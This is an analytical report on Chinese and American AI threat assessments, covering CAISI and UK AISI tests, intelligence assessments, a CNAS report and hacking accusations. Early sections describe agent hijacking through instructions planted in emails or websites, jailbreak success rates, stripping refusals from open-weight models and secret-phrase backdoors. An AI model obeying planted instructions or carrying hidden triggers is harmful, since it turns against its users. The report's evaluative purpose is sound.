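CAISI's first evaluation found that agents based on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times likelier than the American models to "follow malicious instructions designed to derail them from user tasks". This measures how easily the agents are diverted from users' tasks. Shortening the quote to "12 times likelier to follow malicious instructions" makes it sound as if DeepSeek's models are 12 times more willing to help criminals.

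CAISI measured a different threat, which it calls agent hijacking, where the person using the agent is the victim, not the attacker. An attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read, such as an email or a website. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise the day's messages, one of which tells the agent to send the user's password to a stranger. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent deceptive emails, ran malicious software and stole login details.

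The evaluation used jailbreaks to test separately whether the models would help an attacker. R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This ratio also happens to be about 12 to one, so the two findings are easy to confuse. The jailbreak result is the relevant evidence that DeepSeek's models help attackers.

Journalists mostly reported this correctly. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted CAISI's wording in full, including the part about derailing agents from their tasks. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) also presented the models as targets. The think tank CNAS also lists hijacking, along with jailbreaks, among the vulnerabilities it wants the Commerce Department to assess within 72 hours of a major Chinese release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department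 includes CAISI, said the evaluation showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". That claim went beyond the measurements, which covered one Chinese company and no models from any third country.

NIST's announcement gives the ratio without the underlying rates, so 12 times could mean 60% against 5% or 1.2% against 0.1%. The figure is also out of date as a description of Chinese models in general. In July 2026 CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. When an automated system tailored attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

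Hijacking is mainly a concern for organisations that use Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that these models are already widespread in the American economy and that much of their use is hard to track. It also warned that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in the models' behaviour. For example, testing known attacks would not reveal a model that its developer had trained to misbehave only when its input contains a secret phrase. An easily hijacked agent is a disadvantage for a hacker, because the target could plant text that diverts it from its task.

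### Who gains from weak safeguards?

A state that wants to use AI for hacking gains little from weak safeguards because, as with biology, it can remove the refusals from an open-weight model or train its own. CAISI describes its refusal results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse a model, because it tried to get around the refusals only with prompts. Ability scores matter most when judging a state, and even these may be too low because the state's developers may have better unpublished models.

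Weak safeguards help criminals and lone attackers more than they help states, because many of these attackers lack the skill or the computers to retrain a model. They can ask Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused none of UK AISI's tasks and cost about $42 per successful attack. Stronger refusals would deter some of them, but probably not for long, because one skilled person can remove a model's safeguards and share the modified copy with everyone else. Small states with few AI engineers could use that copy too.

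How far a model spreads depends more on whether its developer publishes it than on how often it refuses requests. Once Moonshot had published Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Iranian and North Korean governments and criminal groups all had access to a model that could complete UK AISI's smaller cyber range.

The tests provide almost no evidence of what the Chinese government intends. Much of the skill needed to find flaws in software is also useful for writing and repairing it. Chinese companies want to sell models that can program, so they would probably have produced models with similar scores whether or not Beijing planned to use them for attacks. American models have the highest scores, so if high scores showed hostile intent, the evidence would be strongest against the United States.

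Analysts could learn more about intent from who uses a model, and for what, than from its test results. The House committee's report has an annex on Z.ai, which it calls by its former name, Zhipu, and the Cyberspace Force of China's military. A contract between the two for offensive work would be evidence of intent that no benchmark can provide, although a contract for defending military networks would be much weaker evidence.

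China also has reason to worry about the results, since anyone can use a Chinese model against Chinese companies. A Chinese laboratory can check CAISI's scores by running ExploitBench on the published versions of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The results for American models would be much harder to check, because the institutes tested special versions without the outer filters and did not name the best models in the joint assessment.

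## Two overall assessments of Chinese AI from 2026

Test scores measure what a Chinese model can do, but a minister also wants to know what Beijing will probably do with it. Two American assessments from 2026 tried to cover both. US intelligence agencies released their Annual Threat Assessment on 18 March, and CNAS published "Red Lines" by Daniel Remler, a former State Department adviser on AI, on 12 June. The agencies could use secret intelligence but gave few reasons for their conclusions. Remler relied on public material and interviews and lists his sources in some 200 notes, so readers can check much of his evidence.

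### What the agencies concluded

In the 2026 edition of the annual threat assessment that Congress requires, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) concentrated on threats over the next twelve months. The agencies called AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and China the most capable competitor in it. They wrote that AI could help design weapons and could influence both attack and defence in computer networks, but they did not tie these statements to any country's plans. They did not mention AI in the sections on each rival's hackers and weapons of mass destruction.

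| State | Hacking | Chemical and biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| China | "most active and persistent cyber threat"; still prepositioning | "probably possesses" capabilities that threaten American and allied forces and civilians |
| Russia | Persistent and advanced threat; still prepositioning | Scientists "continue developing new" capabilities; thousands of chemical attacks in Ukraine |
| North Korea | "sophisticated and agile"; steals at least $1 billion a year | Keeps chemical weapons and still pursues agents of contagious disease |
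| Iran | "persistent intent" to attack, but struggled against Israel in 2025 | Before the American-led campaign of 2026, had not given up its intention to do offensive research |

The agencies were much firmer about hacking than about biological weapons. They wrote that hackers from all four countries will "almost certainly" continue their operations, which Directive 203 defines as a probability of 95–99%. They judged that China "probably" has threatening chemical or biological capabilities, which means 55–80% and leaves a 20–45% chance that it has none. They published no confidence levels, so readers cannot tell how good the evidence is for any of these judgements.

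The agencies also grouped chemical and biological weapons together in most of their judgements, so their combined judgement about China's capabilities would be true even if China had only chemical weapons. They separately wrote that China, North Korea and Russia probably have the knowledge and ability to produce and use traditional pathogens and toxins, but that judgement is about capability and doesn't depend on AI.

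They said little about intent. They wrote that rival states probably maintain offensive programmes partly because those states believe the United States and its allies have such weapons. They did not name the states, and it is unclear whether "probably" applies to the programmes or only to the motive. They also expected Russia to keep respecting the norm against large-scale use of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons unless the war in Ukraine changed significantly. They wrote that most states with chemical or biological programmes had developed the weapons for limited purposes such as targeted killings.

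In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard (2026) connected AI with hacking more directly. She told a Senate committee that innovation in AI "will likely accelerate these threats in the cyber domain" and that defenders would use it too. Her only example was an extortion campaign of August 2025 against hospitals, emergency services and others, which she did not attribute to any state. She did not mention GTG-1002, the operation that Anthropic had attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group four months before her testimony. The agencies may have doubted that attribution or preferred another example.

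### What the agencies left out

AI is more prominent in this edition than in the previous two, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The article also calls the extortion campaign "China-run", a description that is not in Gabbard's statement.

Montgomery and Yang gave the agencies a strong grade for their overall analysis of cyber threats, but criticised them for hedging about current operations and about the most likely scenario in a Taiwan crisis. Emilio Iasiello, a cyber intelligence analyst, says they also objected that the agencies had not named Volt Typhoon or Salt Typhoon. He replied in OODA Loop's *Why Restraint Defines the 2026 Threat Assessment* that public assessments often generalise, that companies at risk get the details privately, and that anyone else can read about the groups in indictments and official warnings.

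However, the agencies had named Volt Typhoon only a year earlier. In the 2025 edition, quoted by MeriTalk, they described the group's campaign as preparation for attacks "during crisis or conflict". The omission of the name in 2026 matters little, because the agencies still wrote that China was prepositioning and had shown that it could compromise American infrastructure for use in a conflict. They also estimated that if the United States intervened in a war over Taiwan, its transportation sector would probably face "significant but recoverable disruptions" from Chinese cyberattacks.

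The omission of a sentence about AI is more serious. According to Dawn, the agencies wrote in 2025 that China's military likely planned to use large language models to create fake news, imitate people and "enable attack networks". This was a judgement about intent, with a stated probability, and the 2026 edition contains nothing like it. The agencies may have changed their minds or had other priorities. The 2026 edition also left out foreign interference in elections, for the first time since 2017. The Record reported that when Senator Mark Warner asked why, Gabbard answered that the assessment "matches the prioritization of threats".

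The drop in references to China looks more like part of a general shift towards domestic threats, such as drug trafficking, than a sign that the agencies softened their assessment while Washington was negotiating with Beijing. Domestic threats now come first in the document. Harvard's Belfer Center counted 148 references to China and its leaders in 2025 and 98 in 2026, a fall of a third. References to North Korea fell by almost as much, from 59 to 41, and those to Iran fell from 65 to 51. The missing sentence is not good evidence that China has dropped its plans.

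### Three domains and two routes of harm

Remler organises the dangers of Chinese AI in a grid. Its three rows, or domains, are physical force, people's beliefs, and economic and technological power. Its two columns are the ways Chinese AI could harm the United States: the Chinese Communist Party can use it directly, or it can spread abroad and leave other countries exposed or dependent.

| Domain | The party uses AI itself | Chinese AI spreads abroad |
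|---|---|---|
| Kinetic (physical force) | Weapons, command, intelligence analysis and cyberattacks | Hostile states and groups use open-weight models for military, cyber or biological purposes |
| Cognitive (beliefs) | Surveillance, censorship and influence campaigns | Foreign users' data becomes easier to collect, and party views spread with the models |
| Economic-technological | Industrial strength and self-sufficiency | Foreign companies and governments become dependent |

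Biological weapons appear only in the right-hand column. Remler treats them mainly as weapons that other states or groups might pursue with a downloaded Chinese model, although he also discusses China's own record.

Hacking is harder to place in the grid. Remler classifies each operation by its main purpose, putting sabotage under physical force and espionage under beliefs, and accepts that one intrusion can serve several purposes. Investigators often cannot observe the main purpose, as the dispute over the 2015 agreement on commercial theft showed. The grid is more useful for deciding which government department should respond than for classifying a new intrusion.

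Remler draws on benchmark scores, developers' technical papers on their models, AI companies' threat reports, Chinese military procurement data, and press accounts of how people use the models. These sources mostly concern capability and access. The procurement data come closest to showing what the Chinese military wants, and CSET's analysis of them suggests that some units have begun to use models from Alibaba and DeepSeek for intelligence work.

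His summary is less reliable than his analysis. It lists Baidu among the seven leading Chinese developers, but the main text lists ByteDance instead. It also gives CAISI's "12 times" finding about DeepSeek in the misleading short form, leaving out hijacking, which the main text mentions.

### Absolute and relative measures

American officials often describe Chinese AI by how far it is behind American AI. In its December 2025 report on China's military, the Pentagon wrote that Chinese progress on language models had "narrowed the performance gap", according to DefenseScoop (2025). This comparison does not show whether any Chinese model can carry out a cyberattack.

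Remler argues for judging the models' abilities in absolute terms. He illustrates this with two charts of the same hacking benchmark. One compares the best American and Chinese scores over time and shows a widening gap. The other sets the scores against rough thresholds, from basic break-ins to complex autonomous operations, and shows Chinese models climbing towards the more dangerous levels. Someone who saw only the first chart might think American policy was working.

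Both can be true. Suppose the best Chinese model can break into 10% of small American utilities and the best American model can break into 40%. A year later, the figures are 30% and 80%. The American lead has grown from 30 percentage points to 50, but the Chinese model can now break into three times as many utilities.

CNAS also argues that officials who follow only the gap become complacent when it grows and defeatist when it shrinks. With an absolute measure, they could set a specific goal, such as delaying a certain kind of autonomous attack until 2028, and later check whether they had met it. The approach also produced a testable forecast. Remler expected that Chinese models could become able to meaningfully speed up attacks during 2026, and the British tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro support this forecast, at least for small and poorly defended networks.

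The gap between American and Chinese models still matters for defence. If the utilities in the example used the stronger American model to find and repair their flaws first, the Chinese model might get into far fewer than 30% of them. An absolute score is therefore incomplete without information about the target's defences. Remler accepts that a wider American lead would reduce some risks, though he thinks it would eliminate none.

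Neither measure is quite right for biological weapons, because the relevant quantity is uplift, which varies with the user. Remler himself makes part of this point when he writes that a model's high score on a virology test may not matter much to China's rulers, given the scientific talent they already have.

He also concedes that existing benchmarks do not fully support his approach, and that his findings have "a short shelf life". He was right about the shelf life. In June he complained that Britain's AI Security Institute had never mentioned a Chinese model in its publications, but by late July the institute had published test results for several.

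### Immediate danger in hacking, uncertain danger in biology

Remler expects AI to affect American security most immediately through the Chinese military's hacking. When he wrote, Chinese models could help at individual stages of an attack but still needed human guidance for complex ones. He thinks Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 understated the danger, because no developer can intervene when hackers run a Chinese model on their own machines.

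This is a strong argument about capability and access, but Remler also makes a claim about use in his introduction, where he states that "Chinese AI systems are powering cyber campaigns against U.S. infrastructure". The claim may be true, but he does not support it. For the sentence containing it, he cites a press release by two senators about Chinese hackers who use AI, and CAISI's laboratory tests of DeepSeek. The one Chinese hacking campaign he describes in the main text used Claude, an American model, and he presents it as a preview of what Chinese models "could soon enable".

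His conclusion on biology is more cautious. He calls the risks "concerning, if uncertain", because the most rigorous studies of AI and biological weapons have left out Chinese models. He writes that it remains unclear how the models' knowledge would translate into misuse, and that researchers should look more closely at small and medium-sized authoritarian states. He also thinks outsiders relying on public sources can probably never fully assess how China's military uses AI. To fill some of the gaps, he wants the US Energy Department to run classified tests of Chinese models on military planning, hacking and the design of biological weapons.

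Remler's most striking biological evidence is a drop in how often Chinese models refused harmful questions. On one set of questions, the refusal rate of Tencent's models fell from 98% to 6% between versions, and that of ByteDance's fell from 96% to 7%. The rates recovered after public benchmarks exposed the drop. He infers that developers add safeguards to each model as an afterthought. Carelessness is the better explanation, because if Beijing had wanted dangerous models to spread, it would have had no reason to let the companies repair them. The recovery contradicts his later statement that Chinese developers "have done nothing" about biological risks.

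Remler makes a more serious mistake about the State Department's findings. He writes that the department has consistently raised concerns about Chinese activities "violating Article I" of the Biological Weapons Convention, and cites its 2025 report among others. In that report, the department expressed a concern about China's compliance with Article I but did not find a violation. He also writes that China never verified the dismantling of its old programme "as required under the treaty", but the convention has no verification system. It is fair to criticise China for failing to account for the programme, but Remler's wording makes the legal case against China look stronger than the American government does.

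### From China's political system to its intentions

Remler's argument about intent starts from the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges all Chinese organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work. In his view, no company has the legal basis or political room to refuse the party. He also argues that the party regards AI as a tool of state power. Xi Jinping has called technology "the main arena of international competition", and the policy of military-civil fusion aims to make civilian advances available to the armed forces. Remler concludes that the most important risks come from the nature of the party, and that capable Chinese models will therefore serve its hostile purposes.

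Many companies already work for the state, so the argument does not depend on proof of a secret order. In CSET's data for 2023 and 2024, 70% of the organisations that won AI-related military contracts were firms that reported no state ownership. *Cyber menu 2025*, from Estonia's state cyber agency RIA, says that governments that attribute Chinese cyberattacks increasingly name companies that made them possible. Leaked documents from the Beijing firm GoLaxy describe both a DeepSeek-powered system for influence campaigns and clients that included a Chinese military unit for psychological warfare.

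A 2021 rule strengthens the case further by requiring companies in China to report software flaws to the authorities before disclosing them publicly. As AI models help these companies find more flaws, the state will learn of more of them early, without having to order anyone to hack. A government can also decide to use an existing model within days. Defenders who wait for evidence of that decision may have no time to prepare, so they have good reason to plan for hostile use now.

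But a reason to prepare for something is not evidence that it will happen. The power to compel a company shows that the state has access to what the company makes. That power adds little for an open-weight model, which the Chinese military can download like anyone else. It matters more for unpublished models, customers' data and engineers' help, though governments can also buy such help. Remler mentions reports that the American military used Claude in choosing targets in Iran in 2026, so military access to commercial AI does not require a one-party state.

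China would have the same intelligence law and the same ambitions for AI whether or not it had an offensive biological programme. The argument from its political system therefore cannot show whether China uses AI only for hacking and surveillance or also to develop biological weapons.

History also gives reason to doubt that an analyst can predict a government's behaviour from its political system alone. Soviet leaders could compel any institute in the country, yet they hid a vast biological programme while destroying missiles in front of American inspectors. Chinese hackers' intrusions into foreign companies fell steeply in 2014, although the party's power over the hackers had not shrunk. Both governments' behaviour depended on the weapon, the likely penalty and the chance of getting caught.

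A state's past conduct is better evidence of its intentions, and China's conduct in cyber operations differs greatly from its conduct in biological weapons. Chinese state hackers have spied on foreign governments and companies for decades. In March 2024, CISA and its partners warned that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, was seeking access to infrastructure for "disruptive or destructive cyber activity" in a major crisis or conflict (CISA 2024). Chinese state hackers will therefore almost certainly use capable Chinese models to spy and to gain access to infrastructure.

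It is less certain whether they will use that access for sabotage. Iasiello notes that nobody has tied China, unlike Russia, to destructive attacks. The U.S. Intelligence Community judged that China's leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and have no fixed timetable for unification. A war over Taiwan is the most likely occasion for such sabotage, so the forecast depends mostly on a political decision about Taiwan and only slightly on the quality of Chinese models.

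There is less evidence about biological weapons, and it is older. The United States believes that China had an offensive biological weapons programme until at least the late 1980s, which makes a current one more likely than in a country with no such history. But neither the agencies nor Remler cites a Chinese project that uses AI to develop biological weapons. An analyst can reasonably say that China could use AI in such a programme if it has one, which is close to what the State Department wrote in 2025.

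### The charge against advocates of cooperation

Remler also criticises people in AI safety who favour working with Beijing on shared threats. He writes that their position, whatever its merits on narrow technical questions, is "willfully ignorant" of how the party uses AI safety as an instrument of state power. He names none of these people and gives no source for the claim.

His evidence is an earlier passage on Chinese regulation. Rules from 2022 and 2023 require AI systems to "reflect socialist core values" and refuse to produce content that undermines state power. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which Chinese authorities published in September 2025, lists "challenges to existing social order" among its safety risks. Abroad, Beijing leaves "AI safety" undefined and promotes the United Nations as the main forum for AI governance, where it can build coalitions with developing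 countries. Remler concludes that Chinese AI governance "is not about safety in the Western sense".

The passage shows that Beijing uses the language of safety for censorship and diplomacy, but not that this is all Beijing means by it. Remler cites Sheehan and Singer's (2025) analysis of the same framework for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. They found, in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, that the framework combined the party's usual focus on controlling information with growing concern about the abuse of open models and loss of human control over AI. The newsletter AI Safety in China also reports that a major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against AI-assisted hacking. But it notes that China's official paper on arms control discusses AI only in connection with dual-use chemicals and does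 not address biological or cyber misuse.

The China Media Project (2025), which studies the Chinese press, shares Remler's suspicion. It argued that Western researchers were too ready to believe that Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety were converging, and named Matt Sheehan of Carnegie as an example. But Sheehan had already acknowledged the politics in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), where he wrote that Beijing's safety concerns remained tied to geopolitical competition.

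The charge applies more strongly to anyone who relies mainly on official statements, such as those collected in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by MIRI, an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. A government that wanted only diplomatic advantage would publish much the same statements as one that was sincerely worried. Tests of Chinese models, enforced rules against their misuse, or a decision to withhold a dangerous model would be better evidence, because each requires effort or sacrifice.

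Beijing and Washington can also cooperate against a danger that threatens them both without meaning the same thing by "safety". The U.S. Intelligence Community wrote that rivals "will sometimes have common or overlapping interests", and gave the example of an agreement that Trump and Xi reached in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, in which China promised to stop the flow to North America of chemicals used to make fentanyl. The agencies reported noticeable improvement by March 2026, but said that China was still one of the two main sources and that traffickers continued to evade the controls.

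## Chinese assessments of American conduct

Chinese officials and scholars have to make the same kind of judgement about the United States, which has the strongest AI models and a military command that openly carries out cyberattacks. Their public accusations mostly concern the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and hacks foreign computers. The agency does spy on China, and documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed, for example, that it had broken into the servers of the Chinese company Huawei. An accusation of American hacking is therefore likely to be true even before anyone examines the evidence for it.

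### Accusations against the NSA

In a 2022 report co-written with the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC) accused the NSA of hacking Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an. It claimed that the hackers took control of tens of thousands of network devices and stole more than 140 gigabytes of data (Hong Kong Free Press, 2022). The investigators matched some of the tools to NSA software that a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked in 2016 and 2017, and noted that the intruders worked during American office hours. Western investigators use the same kinds of clue. But anyone could copy the tools after the leak, so a match is weaker evidence of NSA involvement than it would have been before.

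In April 2025 police in Harbin put three alleged NSA employees on a wanted list, accusing them of cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games, which the city had hosted in February. *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents* (Chen, Master and Lee) reports that the police also accused the University of California and Virginia Tech of involvement. According to Fortune (2025), the Chinese report alleged that the NSA had sent "unknown encrypted data packets" to Windows computers in Harbin's province, and it was unclear why the agency would have attacked the Games. CVERC counted hundreds of thousands of attacks on the event, but such totals usually include automated probes. China published few details, and The Record noted that it seldom publishes technical details with its accusations, which raises doubts about them.

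China also alleged that the Americans had used AI-powered tools against the Games, according to Defensemirror's *Chinese Police Accuses 3 U.S. NSA Operatives of Cyber Attacks* (2025). Outsiders cannot check this claim or Bessent's statement about the French supermarkets, because doing so would require evidence from the attackers' side, and neither government has published any.

The accusation concerning the National Time Service Center is better documented, though it did not depend on AI. The center keeps China's standard time and supplies it to the finance, power, transport and defence sectors. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of stealing data from employees' phones in 2022 and later using 42 hacking tools against the center's networks. Fortune (2025) reports that the ministry said it had evidence but gave none in its post. However, China's computer emergency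 team, CNCERT, published a technical analysis, and The Record corrected an article that had said there was no evidence. The analysis names several malicious programs and the network addresses that controlled them, according to Efficient Ops's summary, *NSA‑Backed Attack on China's Time‑keeping Center*.

The security company Rescana had medium confidence in the attribution to the NSA and complained that no technical material was public. It apparently overlooked CNCERT's analysis, which names programs, but outsiders can learn much less from names than from copies they can examine. One of the names, New_Dsz_Implant, seems to refer to DanderSpritz, an NSA toolkit that the Shadow Brokers leaked, so the doubt about copied tools applies here too.

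The ministry also claimed that the hackers wanted to preposition tools that could "paralyze" the timing system, according to the Chinese outlet City News Service. American agencies drew a similar conclusion about Volt Typhoon, but they had better evidence, because that group entered many networks of little intelligence value and took almost nothing. The Chinese case involves one victim, and stealing data from employees' phones looks like espionage.

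An analyst should therefore judge the break-in and the plan for sabotage separately. Suppose, for illustration, that the analyst starts with an 80% probability that the NSA hacked the center and a 20% probability that the agency meant to sabotage it. Suppose too that Beijing is twice as likely to make each charge if it is true as if it is false. The charges then raise the first probability to 89%, but the second only to 33%.

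### The claim that Volt Typhoon is an invention

In 2024 CVERC published several reports claiming that the United States had invented the Chinese role in Volt Typhoon. It argued that the group was a criminal gang called Dark Power, and that American agencies had blamed China to get larger budgets. Its main technical evidence was an overlap between network addresses linked to Volt Typhoon and to Dark Power. This evidence is weak because unrelated hackers often rent or hijack the same machines.

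CVERC also pointed to Marble, a CIA tool that WikiLeaks exposed in 2017, and said that American agencies could use it to frame another country by planting foreign-language text in malicious software. Even if that is right, it does not show that they did so in this case.

Some evidence that the intrusions were real comes from outside the US government. The security company Dragos investigated an intrusion at a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, where the hackers had stayed in the network for more than 300 days. The Chinese delegation's reported remarks in Geneva are also hard to reconcile with the idea that the group was invented. CVERC's claim about Volt Typhoon is therefore much weaker than CNCERT's claim about the time center.

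Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, concluded in early 2024 that Chinese accusations generally lacked technical proof and often recycled leaked American documents. CNCERT's later analysis was better, but American accusations are still easier to check. Several governments and competing companies have examined victims of Chinese hacking, whereas Beijing controls access to most Chinese victims and foreign investigators rarely see their networks. Outsiders should therefore have less confidence in the Chinese cases, but the lack of access does not make the alleged hacking any less likely.

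### Chinese writing on AI and nuclear command

Chinese military and civilian scholars fear that hackers using AI could find flaws in the systems that control China's nuclear weapons, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 survey by Alex Lewis Richter. The hackers' software might also rewrite itself to avoid detection. Some scholars cite as precedents American efforts under Presidents Bush and Obama to sabotage North Korea's nuclear programme with cyberattacks.

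Analysts at China's National University of Defense Technology argued in 2021 that such an attack could increase the pressure to use nuclear weapons. If China's warning or command systems suddenly failed, its leaders might suspect that an American strike was imminent. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so they would have minutes to decide. Finding out who was behind an intrusion usually takes much longer, and France needed four weeks to blame Iran for the supermarket attack.

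The danger would be greatest if China adopted launch on warning, a policy of firing its missiles after detecting an attack but before the first warheads landed. The Pentagon believes China is building sensors that would give it this option. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, but a false warning could convince its leaders that the other side had already launched a nuclear attack.

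Some Chinese authors also warn that terrorists or other third parties could use what they call "smart intrusions" to turn nuclear powers against each other. Others worry about faked recordings of leaders, or about an enemy feeding false data to an AI system that screens warnings.

To guard against cyberattacks, they recommend defensive measures such as adding backup networks and making infrastructure harder to map. Most of the works in the survey date from 2018 to 2021, before today's AI models, and many are by academics who don't speak for the military command. The works are good evidence that Chinese experts fear an American attack of this kind, but they do not show that the United States plans one, just as the Chinese textbook passage on "ethnic genetic attacks" did not show that China plans those.

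A government that fears attack can also prepare its own attacks. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that leaked documents appeared to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure, and possibly for training AI to help. A training platform is stronger evidence of preparation than anything in the academic articles, because someone had to fund and build it.

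### The model China could not get

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic shared it with selected organisations for defensive work rather than releasing it to the public. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* lists only American partners, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation.

At a private meeting in Singapore that month, a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic staff for access to the model, and the staff refused. TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which summarises a New York Times report, says that American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. The request alarmed the officials, but by itself it is poor evidence of hostile intent, because a government would want the model whether it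 wanted to attack American networks or repair its own.

The American partners could use Mythos to find flaws in their products before an attacker did. Chinese users benefit when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs software they also use, but software made only for the Chinese market gets no such help. Chinese companies could therefore become relatively easier targets even if the United States never attacked them.

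*Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that in June Qihoo 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not leave in American hands alone. His company announced a rival, Tulongfeng. *China claims to have developed AI ‘cyber nuclear weapon’* (Titcomb, 2026) reports that Zhou admitted Tulongfeng was less powerful than Mythos but said it could match Mythos when combined with his company's other tools. Zhou sells security products, so he has a commercial reason to exaggerate both the danger and his remedy. Critics raised the same objection to Anthropic's warnings. The Pentagon also accuses Qihoo 360 of ties to Chinese intelligence, which is another reason to be cautious about the investigations of the NSA that the company helped to write.

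Officials in Beijing were more worried in private than in public, according to an August Bloomberg report that relied on unnamed sources. They feared that the United States could use models such as Mythos as offensive weapons, and asked why China could not have them for normal purposes (OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi* reproduces the report's opening).

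The clearest official statement came in September from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. In an article in the journal of China's internet regulator, he cited Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability and warned of serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. Martin points out that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. His judgement was about capability, much like the State Department's sentence on what China could do with public AI tools. The first danger he listed, ahead of hacking, was AI's threat to China's political system through rumours and hostile propaganda.

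Chen had warned about foreign attacks on Chinese infrastructure before these models existed. Liu reported that, in an earlier article in the same journal, Chen said energy, finance and transport networks had become key targets. Mythos may have made him more worried, but he already suspected the United States.

### What American conduct shows

Chinese analysts can find good evidence of offensive intent in what American officials say openly. US Cyber Command, a branch of the military, is tasked with offensive operations, among other things, and its commander said in 2022 that it had carried some out in support of Ukraine. In 2024 the command told Congress about a task force working on AI for its operations. The United States therefore very likely uses AI in some hacking, as China does. This evidence does not show that the United States has used a particular model to attack China.

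Other American conduct is more ambiguous. The NSA tested Mythos by looking for flaws in classified American systems, according to Titcomb. This is defensive work, but flaws in software that China also uses could be used in attacks. In June the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, and the company shut them off worldwide. The government first let Mythos 5 return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026), then lifted the restrictions at the end of the month (Sobhan, 2026).

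Chinese commentators see episodes such as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as proof that Washington makes companies serve the state. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* quotes one who, writing about the dispute, called national security "a political tool". Their view resembles Remler's argument about Chinese companies, and the American government can clearly pressure a developer. But Anthropic argued with the Pentagon in public, which a Chinese developer could hardly do with the PLA.

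The cryptography disclosures of December 2026 gave Chinese analysts a more specific reason for suspicion. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not name the affected algorithms.

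Constantin's *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026) reports that the NSA briefed Britain's NCSC, whose chief technical officer called the discovery new and valid but no immediate threat. There is no public sign that anyone briefed Beijing. On 2 December, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in its own notice but found no immediate and widespread threat in a statement issued with two other agencies, according to the Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

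The American government thus knew about the weaknesses before the rest of the world. Outsiders cannot tell how long this advantage lasted, because the companies are keeping the exact dates of discovery secret. Analysts who worry about China's rule that companies must report software flaws to the state first should recognise a similar advantage here, although the two companies have not said that any law forced them to report.

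| American conduct | US uses the models for attack | US uses them only for defence |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Command carries out offensive operations | Fits | Fits less well |
| NSA tested Mythos on American systems | Fits | Fits |
| Anthropic refused China access to Mythos | Fits | Fits |
| AI companies told Washington first about weak cryptography | Fits | Fits |
| Washington publicly urged a faster move to new encryption | Fits less well | Fits |

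The public warning is the best evidence that Washington did not mean to exploit the weaknesses for long. An agency that wanted to keep reading foreign messages would have had reason to stay silent, because Chinese organisations can also act on the warning and change their encryption. New encryption would not protect messages that the NSA had already recorded, and the agency might still be able to decrypt those if the weaknesses prove practical to exploit.

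### The biological laboratory claims

After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia accused the United States of funding biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. China's Foreign Ministry repeated the accusation and said the United States controlled 336 biological laboratories in 30 countries. The United States did fund laboratories in Ukraine. The Pentagon says it supported 46 Ukrainian laboratories, health facilities and diagnostic sites over about two decades, under a programme that grew out of efforts to secure the remains of the Soviet weapons complex.

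Russia published contracts, lists of pathogens and orders to destroy samples. These documents fit public health work at least as well as weapons work. A laboratory that diagnoses anthrax needs anthrax samples for comparison, and the World Health Organization had advised Ukraine to destroy dangerous pathogens so that shelling would not release them. Russia also cited an American patent for a drone that could release infected mosquitoes, but a patent does not show that anyone built the device. Russia produced no evidence of large-scale production, filled weapons or an order to make them.

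In March 2022 the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that the UN was not aware of any biological weapons programme in Ukraine. The UN had no mandate to investigate and had not inspected the laboratories, so this was weaker than a finding that no programme existed. Russia then called a formal meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention's members, which took place in September. The United States and Ukraine answered Russia's questions there, but the members could not agree on a conclusion.

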